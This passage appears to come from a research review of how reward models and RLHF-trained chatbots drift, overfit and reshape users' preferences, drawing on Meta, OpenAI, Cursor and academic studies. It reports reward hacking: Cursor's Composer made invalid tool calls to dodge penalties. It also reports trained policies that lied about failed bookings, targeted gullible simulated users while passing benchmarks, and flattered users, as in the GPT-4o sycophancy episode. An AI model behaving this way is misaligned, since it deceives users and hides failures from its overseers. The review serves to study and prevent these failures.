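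Nie and colleagues tested four reward models on four batches of comparisons, dated from 23 September to 29 December 2024. Each reward model had trained on every batch up to its own date. The batches contain static comparisons, in which annotators judge the last reply in an existing conversation, and interactive ones, in which they chat with a character and judge its replies turn by turn. The table gives accuracy in percent as static/interactive.

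| Trained up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
| November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

Within a month, the September model lost about two thirds of its advantage over random guessing on static comparisons, and it did no better than chance on interactive ones. Retraining restored accuracy on each new batch with almost no loss of accuracy on the old ones. No later model scored more than 2 points below an earlier one on a batch that both had trained on. This agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding that keeping every comparison works best, and extends it to human labels and a much larger reward model.

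The September model did no worse on the December batch than on the October one. If preferences or replies had drifted steadily, its accuracy should have kept falling. This suggests that a reward model learns the peculiarities of its training batch, such as the topics or the models that wrote the replies, along with more general preferences.

Part of the drop could also come from the test setup. If a batch's training and test comparisons share conversations, a reward model's accuracy on the batch it was trained on will be too high, and the drop on the next batch will look too large. Nie and colleagues don't explain how they split the batches, and their table doesn't give the number of comparisons.

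### Why the cause of the drop is unclear

Meta released three new versions between the September and December batches. It also let characters send images unprompted and changed the questions it asked annotators during the project. The replies, the conversations and possibly the users changed together, so a change in either the policy or the mix of users could have caused the drop.

Preference drift among the annotators is a less likely cause, because the December model fits all four batches about equally well. If annotators had reversed their judgements of similar pairs, one model could fit both the old and the new labels only by distinguishing between the batches. Nie and colleagues credit the compatibility of the labels to changing the annotation guidelines as little as possible.

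Because those guidelines were stable, the table also can't show whether users' preferences drifted. A retrained reward model could predict the annotators' newest labels well and still mispredict what users want.

Relabelling some September pairs in December would have shown whether the annotators' judgements had changed. Having them compare replies that the December policy generated for September prompts would have isolated the effect of the new policy.

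Meta's reward model favoured English replies to people writing in Hindi. To correct this, the team collected extra comparisons and added examples of the failure to the policy's training data. On a deliberately hard test set, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. Such an error would barely lower a reward model's average accuracy if few test conversations were in Hindi, but it would matter more as the number of Hindi-speaking users grew.

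### Version 12 and the win-rate ceiling

Before each release, the team also calculates a win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model scores the new version's reply above the old version's. It calculates one for user traffic and one for internal traffic (conversations with staff and contractors). The table compares these win rates with the change in engagement that the A/B tests found after launch, all in percent.

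| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2 | 49.7 | −0.4 | +3.5 |
| 9 | 53.6 | 59.4 | +1.7 | +1.4 |
| 10 | 63.7 | 65.8 | +2.1 | +3.8 |
| 11 | 66.5 | 63.7 | +4.5 | +18.2 |
| 12 | 70.7 | 43.7 | +0.1 | −2.9 |
| 13 | 58.8 | 57.3 | +2.1 | +19.4 |
| 14 | 68.1 | 57.3 | +8.8 | +11.2 |
| 15 | 55.7 | 50.3 | +0.4 | +5.0 |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic but the worst result with users. Depth fell (95% interval −5.6% to −0.2%) while breadth hardly changed, so an influx of occasional users probably doesn't explain the fall. Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy had overfitted the reward model and had moved to replies that the reward model scored unreliably.

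They responded by setting a ceiling of 65% on win rates, with a preferred level near 60%. They report that versions 13 to 15 stayed below this ceiling and that engagement recovered. But by their own figures, version 14 reached 68.1% on user traffic, and it had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 also exceeded the ceiling and did very well.

The correlation between the win rate on user traffic and the gain in breadth is 0.85 without version 12 and 0.50 with it. This fits the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured in simulation. But one failure isn't enough to locate the peak, especially when a very successful version had a win rate only 2.6 points lower than version 12.

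The gap between the two win rates is a more promising warning sign. It was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for the other versions. Nie and colleagues now monitor this gap too, but they have only one failure to explain, and several other rules would have identified version 12 just as well.

The A/B tests also measure whole releases, including changes outside the reward model. Image generation on request raised breadth by 1.7%, nearly all of version 9's gain, and unprompted images were the main reason for version 10's gain. Meta counts seven of the eight public versions as improvements on both measures, but the table shows six, and only four of those have statistically clear gains on both.

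Users' attachment to the old model can also distort such tests. *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, from MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye, reports that long-term users often rejected a better model because a familiar character suddenly sounded different, and some manually switched back to the old one. MiniMax eventually built a way to run tests only on characters that users hadn't met before.

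### Old replies inside new prompts

In a long conversation, the policy wrote half of the history that serves as the prompt, so a new policy changes the prompts as well as the replies. The earlier formula for the three kinds of change doesn't account for this, because it assumes that policy shift alters only the replies.

Meta's reinforcement learning uses fixed conversation histories and trains only the next reply, so older prompts contain replies by older policies. Nie and colleagues tested whether this matters by training two copies of the same starting model, one on prompts from the latest model's traffic and the other on prompts from earlier versions' traffic. In an A/B test, the model trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than the other.

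The gain in depth is larger than the gain from most of the full releases, so refreshing prompts may be as valuable as refreshing comparisons. But recent prompts also cover newer topics and may come from different users. The experiment doesn't show whether the benefit came from these differences or from histories that match the policy's current style. Having the latest model rewrite its side of the old conversations would have distinguished these explanations.

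A model can also pick up old habits from the conversation history. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis couldn't affect the score directly. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to language models' tendency to copy the style of earlier turns, which already contained emojis in these conversations.

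Copying explains why the policy uses emojis at all, but less clearly why it began using more. The reward model may have scored cheerful wording higher, and cheerful replies tend to contain emojis. Removing emojis from the prompts as well would have tested this, but the paper doesn't report such a run.

The team now also removes overused phrases such as "OMG" from the fine-tuning examples and the reinforcement-learning prompts, which cut repetitive phrases in live traffic by 60%. Correcting only the reward model may therefore not fully remove an unwanted behavior.

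### Why reactions and continued chats mislead

Labels from users would avoid the gap between users and annotators, and they cost almost nothing. Meta trained models to predict several user reactions, including whether a user gives a thumbs-up and whether the user writes again within ten minutes. These models mostly ranked versions the same way as the preference reward model. Their scores also rose from version 7 to version 12, so Meta would not have detected the failed version from them.

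Nie and colleagues found four problems with using them as rewards:

- Users often ignore an early clarifying question and give the thumbs-up to the final answer, so the model favours long answers over questions.
- Many thumbs-ups come at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the model rewards flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs greatly between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation. The model can predict reactions by recognising the activity, without judging the reply.
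- The model relies on how satisfied the user seemed in earlier turns.

The last two help explain why a model can predict reactions well and still be a poor reward. Suppose users who are enjoying a conversation continue it 90% of the time, and bored users 40% of the time, whatever the next reply says. A model that recognises enjoyment predicts continuation quite accurately. But training compares several replies to the same conversation, and the user's mood beforehand is the same for all of them, so these predictions don't help rank the replies. Continuation is also ambiguous, because a user may write again to correct a mistake or leave because the answer was complete.

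*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes two general difficulties behind such errors. A missing reaction isn't a negative label, since a satisfied user may do nothing, and some replies are more likely than others to draw a reaction. Suppose clarifying questions satisfy 90% of users and final answers 60%, but satisfied users react to 1% of the questions and 10% of the answers. The thumbs-up rates are then 0.9% and 6%, the reverse of the true order. Collecting more reactions would make these rates more precise but wouldn't correct the order.

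Meta now uses the reaction models only as extra scores when it selects replies for fine-tuning. MiniMax also found raw reactions too noisy to train on. It has annotators act as users of the live product, corrects for differences in how active they are and when they chat, and discards popular but low-quality replies. In its analysis, session length was a good predictor of satisfaction, and a stronger one than the number of turns. Training on the cleaned data still often overfitted by the second pass, so MiniMax stops when replies start to lose variety.

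Written feedback may be more useful than button taps. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) extracted 186,000 training examples from users' feedback in a public chat log. Its reward model matched or beat conventional ones, and it improved with feedback from more users. But this evidence comes from offline tests and a policy trained outside any product.

*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes another difficulty in filtering such logs. When feedback differs sharply from what a model predicts, the model can't distinguish valuable new information from noise. A filter that removes surprising feedback would hide the first signs of preference drift, as label flipping would.

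### Training for Love reactions

Another Meta team (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did use a reaction directly as a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI chatbot would get a Love reaction, a heart emoji that users can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The team built a training set of a million replies, 10% of which had Love reactions.

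The Love reaction was chosen partly because it correlated with users coming back. New users whose share of first-day messages with a Love reaction was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This correlation doesn't show that causing more Love reactions would make users return.

The reward model's average score on 10,000 prompts predicted the change in Love reactions in A/B tests, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten models that had not been trained on its scores. Han and colleagues then trained three policies, giving the Love score a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Each policy answered at least a million prompts from users.

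| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to about 28 more Love reactions per 100,000 messages. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both trained policies produced about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the more strongly trained one sometimes included a goodbye in every reply, even when the user had typed gibberish.

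The extra farewells came from a pattern in the data. Users tend to give Love reactions as a conversation ends, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. At that rate, the extra farewells alone would raise Love reactions by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have other causes, and Han and colleagues point mainly to a more cheerful tone.

In this case the reward model correctly predicted that Love reactions would rise, but a Love reaction is a poor measure of what users want from the whole conversation. Retraining on fresh reactions would correct a reward model that predicts reactions badly, as version 12's reward model predicted engagement badly. It would not stop a policy from saying goodbye too early while users still react to goodbyes with Love.

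The paper's results also show drops in the helpfulness score of 4% and 16% for the two weights, and a decline in safety, although its introduction says that training maintained both. The percentages are hard to interpret because a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero. As a remedy, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted Love reactions only when a reply's helpfulness score is already high.

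### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it reported that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

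Suppose flattery lowers a reply's primary score by 1 point and raises its thumbs-up score by 2. If the thumbs-up score has a weight of 0.4, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.2 points. At a weight of 0.6, flattery raises it by 0.2 points, and training starts to encourage it. Several small changes can together make flattery raise the total reward, even if none of them would alone.

OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and reports no experiment that removes one change at a time. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports a firmer internal conclusion that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because its possible failures are poorly understood.

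Most of OpenAI's checks missed the problem:

- Offline evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good.
- None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had research under way on related problems.
- In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem.

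OpenAI released the update because it trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts, a decision it later called wrong. In Hill and Valentino-DeVries's somewhat different account of the warning, employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to validate users and had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. They also report that participants in A/B tests were more likely to return to this version daily.

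An A/B test could not have caught this failure if it counted flattery as success. The thumbs-up reward and the test's measures both relied on what users liked at the time, so they shared an error. The scores from Meta's reward model for version 12 came from annotators' comparisons, so Meta's engagement tests were more independent of that model, and they did expose the failure.

OpenAI says it now treats behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and offer an optional early trial of some updates. Its first account also included a plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

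The rollback only partly fixed the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also among those that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### Faster updates from live feedback

Some products now learn from users much more often than Meta's characters did. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chooses which model answers each request. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals such as when users switch models and which responses they prefer. However, the router learns which model to choose, not how to write a reply.

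*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding company Cursor updates the policy itself. Cursor releases a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours, trained with rewards based on how users respond to the current version. The model that generated the data is nearly the same as the one being trained, so there is little policy shift to correct. In A/B tests, the share of edits that users kept rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

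*AIGQ* (2026) made a more direct comparison in a related setting, search suggestions on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. It tested the suggestions for ten days with and without daily reinforcement learning on users' clicks, and the daily updates consistently raised the click-through rate. This is good evidence for frequent updates when clicks are the goal, but the reward and the measure of success were both based on clicks.

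Fast updates also let a model learn to exploit errors in the reward quickly. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, which avoided any penalty. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise Composer for code it hadn't written. By contrast, Meta's thumbs-up models undervalued clarifying questions.

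Cursor noticed the second problem because it was tracking how often Composer edited code, and it then changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are easier to catch with real users than in simulations. Their argument is more convincing for code than for flattery, because users can test code by running it but may enjoy being flattered.

### A reward for one personality spreads to others

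A reward meant for a few users can also change what everyone else sees. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how ChatGPT came to mention goblins and gremlins more often in its replies. Use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the mentions, a rate per reply about 78 times that of all other replies.

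The cause was a reward that OpenAI designed to encourage that personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other replies to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only when the personality was switched on, but during training the words also became more common when it was off, by nearly the same proportion.

OpenAI thinks it then reinforced the habit by fine-tuning later models on replies from reinforcement learning. Iterated RLHF carries a similar risk whenever a developer reuses a policy's replies. New human comparisons can correct a habit only if raters notice and dislike it, and one mention of a goblin in a reply is easy to overlook.

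OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then and showed the habit even though it never had that personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the habit.

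## Assistants that change the preferences they are trained on

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins spread from one personality to the rest of the model. An assistant's habits can also spread to its users, who then judge later replies differently. In earlier sections, a reward model was accurate if it predicted the choices people would make. That definition is ambiguous if using the assistant for months changes which reply someone would choose.

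The change feeds back into training in five steps:

1. The policy replies to users.
2. Its replies change what some users want from later replies.
3. Those users label new comparisons, or react with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
4. The developer trains the next reward model on the labels.
5. The next policy learns to satisfy the changed preferences, and its replies may change users further.

In auto-induced preference change, the assistant itself changes users' preferences, so training can reward it for making users easier to please. Drift with outside causes, such as a new job, also changes the labels, but the assistant can't raise its score by causing more of it.

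### Whose judgement counts

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. In the standard model, an action $a_t$ moves the world from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ and earns a reward. Their version adds the person's cognitive state $\theta_t$, which includes preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects judgement. Actions can change it, with probabilities

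$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, which can score any step, even one that happens while the person is in another state. The assistant influences a person if the person's cognitive state evolves differently than it would if the assistant did nothing.

Training maximises the sum of the scores $R_\theta$ over all $H$ steps, so the developer must choose which $\theta$ to use when scoring each step. It can be the initial state $\theta_0$, the current state $\theta_t$, the final state $\theta_H$, or a privileged state $\theta^*$ that the developer treats as authoritative.

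In one example, an assistant can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and conspiracy content at −100. As a believer, he scores doing nothing at −100 and conspiracy content at 100. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 100 by any of the first three standards. Always showing the content earns −1,000 by the initial standard, 800 by the current one and 1,000 by the final one.

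A second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, distinguishes all three. Derek longs to be a poet. The assistant can encourage him to become one, but he would dislike being a poet once he was one. The table shows the best policy under each of the eight standards that Carroll and colleagues compare.

| Standard | Who judges each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | The person at the start | Do nothing | Always encourage |
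| Current | The person at that moment | Always show | Do nothing |
| Final | The person at the end | Always show | Encourage, then stop at the last step |
| Privileged | One chosen state | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would be without the assistant | Do nothing | Always encourage |
| Constrained current | The person at that moment, with influence forbidden | Do nothing | Do nothing |
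| Myopic | The person at that moment, looking one step ahead | Do nothing | Always encourage |
| Unanimous | Every state the person could reach | Do nothing | Do nothing |

The final standard has an odd result for Derek. Stopping at the last step returns him to his original ambition, and with that ambition, he approves of all the time he spent as an unhappy poet.

### Objections to each standard

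**The initial standard can keep people stuck in their starting preferences.** If Bob had started as a believer, the best policy would keep showing him conspiracy theories and would draw him back if he lost interest. One alternative is to accept natural shifts, the changes a person would have gone through anyway. But this gives up on helping people improve beyond those changes, and the best policy would still make Derek a poet.

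**The current standard adds up scores that the same person gives before and after their preferences change.** Its defenders can argue that the person living through a moment is the right judge of it, so if Bob's scores are correct, converting him is correct too. Carroll and colleagues reply that the two Bobs' scores have no common scale. The natural Bob could block the influence by lowering his score from −100 to −2,000, and the believing Bob could then restore it by raising his own scores.

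They also describe a person who scores inaction 5 and influence 0 in the original state, and 25 and 20 in the influenced state. The person prefers inaction in both states. Yet over ten steps, constant inaction earns 50, while influencing the person nine times and then choosing inaction earns 185. The two sets of scores differ only by a constant of 20, which Bradley-Terry comparisons can't determine. This ambiguity is harmless when training compares replies to one conversation, but not when training adds up rewards over many turns and the policy affects which state the user is in.

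**The final standard gives the assistant the most freedom to influence people.** It is meant to reflect that people often judge better in hindsight. But for Bob, even a single step of conspiracy content scores 100, against 10 for doing nothing, because he judges it after he has come to believe it. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to this standard because annotators judge a reply after it may have flattered or misled them. The comparison is loose, since it treats each token as a step that might change the annotator's mind.

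**Someone has to choose the privileged standard.** A developer might choose the preferences of the person's calm and well-informed self. If that choice is right, Carroll and colleagues do not object to the resulting behaviour, but they doubt that any reward-learning method can infer those preferences from ordinary feedback. Optimising for the chosen self's preferences can also move people away from them, as happens to Derek if his ambitious self is the standard.

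**Looking only one step ahead doesn't rule out influence on users.** An episode in dialogue training is usually a single reply, but a single reply can still flatter the user, and its label can depend on what the user does later. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict whether a user will return next week, deploys the policy that picks the reply with the highest prediction, and retrains on the results. Carroll and colleagues show that repeating this amounts to policy iteration, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and so approaches the best long-term policy. The result assumes accurate predictions and an otherwise stable environment.

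**Under the cautious standards, the best choice is often to do nothing.** The constrained standard forbids even welcome influence. The unanimous standard allows influence only if every possible self finds the policy at least as good as inaction. A policy can meet that condition for someone stuck between two careers who would be happier in either, but few cases are so clear. Carroll and colleagues reply that if no policy passes, perhaps the developer should ask whether to build the system at all.

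No formula can settle the choice from the rewards alone. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who has the same rewards as Bob. When she is tired, she doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she has energy, she is glad of the nudges. Many people would want the assistant to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but any rule based only on the rewards must treat them the same way. These are toy cases with known rewards, so they show that each standard can fail but not how often it would fail in a real product.

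### Refreshing or freezing the reward model

Suppose 52% of a chatbot's users prefer a flattering reply to a plain one, and the reference model writes each kind equally often. In each round, the developer fits a new reward model to fresh labels and trains the ideal policy with $\beta=0.1$. The share of users who prefer flattery then moves a fifth of the way towards the share of flattering replies.

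| Round | Users who prefer flattery | Reward difference | Flattering replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.08 | 69% |
| 2 | 55% | 0.22 | 90% |
| 3 | 62% | 0.50 | 99% |
| 4 | 70% | 0.83 | over 99% |

Each reward model exactly captures the preferences of the users who labelled its data. Accuracy on held-out labels rises from 52% to 70% across successive models because users' opinions become less divided. A developer who tracked only this accuracy would conclude that retraining was going well.

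Discounting old labels helps when drift has outside causes, but it speeds up the loop in which an assistant changes users' preferences and is then trained on them. Old labels slow the reward model's response to the changed preferences, and they are the developer's only record of what users wanted before. Carroll and colleagues make a related point with their example of Bob, who would ask for more conspiracy theories each time a new reward model was trained on his feedback.

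If the developer freezes the first reward model instead, the policy keeps flattering in 69% of replies rather than escalating, but it still influences users' preferences. By the fourth round, 60% of users prefer flattery, and the share keeps rising toward 69%.

A frozen reward model can also become inaccurate when users' preferences change for good reasons. Someone learning to program may want every line explained at first, but only the code after a month, because the assistant has taught them well. A reward model trained on their earlier preferences would keep favouring long explanations that they no longer want.

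To decide which labels to trust, the developer therefore needs somebody to judge whether the change in preferences was good, because knowing whether the assistant caused it isn't enough.

### Training on simulated users' feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a policy learns when users' reactions are the reward. The policy started as an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that already had safety training. Language models played the users, and the policy trained on their positive and negative ratings over repeated rounds, without a separate reward model. The table shows the four settings.

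| Setting | What earns good ratings | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful wish, such as drug use | To encourage the wish |
| Booking | Hiding that the booking tool failed | To lie about the booking or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | The user trying something harmful and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Agreement | To endorse extreme views |

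Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

At first every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of these users in the therapy setting to 2%. The policy learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes, while behaving properly with the other 98%. It did so even when the descriptions didn't call the users gullible. A problem confined to 2% of users would hardly change average scores, and these policies scored the same as the original model on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

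Two safeguards worked only in part:

- Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training set, barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting. It did improve scores on the public tests, which could give a developer false confidence.
- Having GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, though, the policy stopped lying and began steering users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

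Most of this evidence shows manipulation rather than changed preferences. In the therapy, booking and politics settings, users rate replies by a fixed rule, which the policy learns to exploit. Only the advice setting includes the second step of the loop, because users' experience after following the advice affects their later ratings. Williams and colleagues call that setting unrealistic because the simulated users are designed to enjoy the harmful choice. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, where the theory predicts stronger incentives to influence users, but training was too unstable to increase the harm significantly.

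### Effects on real people

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In one, 804 participants read about a conflict for which most human judges had blamed the narrator, then read an AI reply that either supported or criticised the narrator. In the other, 800 participants talked with an assistant for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past. The table gives the effect of the sycophantic version relative to the non-sycophantic one, on seven-point scales.

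| Outcome | Written conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Participants also rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again. A reward model trained on their ratings would have learned to favour sycophancy, as happened when OpenAI added thumbs-up data to GPT-4o's training.

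The expanded version in *Science*, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), describes three experiments with 2,405 people and reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, however, Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people AI advice on 30 kinds of decision. On average, the advice moved them away from their initial leanings, contrary to most surveyed experts' predictions. The assistant flattered people and favoured their side, but the information in its advice usually outweighed this.

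These results conflict less than they appear to. Cheng and colleagues compared two assistants, so they did not measure where participants would have ended up without one. Schwardmann measured how far people moved from their starting views, and found that making the assistant more sycophantic weakened its moderating effect. In both cases, more sycophancy left people more attached to their original view. The studies do disagree about whether people prefer a more sycophantic assistant, since Schwardmann's participants did not.

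*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) measures changes in preference directly. In two experiments, people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human for the next such conversation. They chose immediately afterwards, so the effect might fade. The project also includes a month-long experiment with OpenAI that randomly assigns people to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations, which can test whether changes last.

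*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a change in how people feel about each other. In its three-week trial, participants either talked every other day to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or were in a control group without AI.

Real people change after talking to an assistant, at least in the short term, and some of them reward the behaviour that changed them. But these experiments measured beliefs about a conflict, decisions, feelings about other people and willingness to use AI. To show that an assistant changes the preferences it is trained on, a developer would need to know whether months of flattering replies make someone more likely to pick the flattering reply in a new comparison.

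### Control groups, delayed judgements and outside annotators

A developer could use a control group to test whether a new policy changes users' preferences. A random group of users stays on the old policy while the others get the new one, and both groups judge the same pairs of replies. Outside events affect both groups, so a difference between their judgments shows the new policy's influence.

The group has to stay unexposed for a long time. In the flattery example, it takes about 1,700 people in each group to distinguish the 55% after one round from the original 52%. After three rounds the gap is 18 points, and it takes only about 60. Ordinary A/B tests that compare each version with the last would measure only the small change from each round.

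The three-week trial shows that researchers can run such a comparison, but it doesn't test whether training on the control group's labels would prevent harmful influence. A reward model trained on those labels would follow the natural-shifts standard, so it would also fail to reflect what the beginner had learned about programming. An old policy has influenced its users too, so it isn't the same as no assistant.

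Delayed judgements help when the harm from a reply appears later. A user who praised the assistant for a booking will judge it differently after finding a problem with the booking at the airport. Carroll and colleagues cite YouTube's successful tests of longer horizons to reduce clickbait, but warn that longer horizons can also reward slower kinds of influence, such as building a habit. Waiting doesn't help in Bob's case, because as a believer he is even happier with the assistant a month later. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction has the same limit.

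Outside annotators don't depend on the assistant they are judging, and the policy usually has no information about them as individuals. Williams and colleagues argue that it therefore can't target one annotator's weaknesses, only those that annotators share. They cite a user study in which RLHF made models better at convincing people of wrong answers, so shared weaknesses are still a problem. The protection against individual targeting is weaker when annotators chat with the model before judging it, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did and some of Meta's annotators do, because the conversation reveals something about them.

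Outside annotators' judgements aren't fixed either. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that training people or changing the question they answered altered the preferences they stated. The training led to reward functions closer to the intended one, so such influence can be useful. But a developer who changes the annotation guidelines between rounds could mistake the resulting shift in annotators' answers for a change in users' preferences.

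Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people form preferences partly through using technology and even through answering questions about what they want, so a reward model has no untouched preference to match. They propose that an assistant should instead keep preference changes within limits, including that people endorse the changes on reflection and that the changes don't result from manipulation. Their account describes the programmer's case well, but the proposal isn't backed by an experiment, and endorsement is hard to use as a test because Bob endorses his new beliefs, while Diana doesn't endorse the nudge before she exercises.
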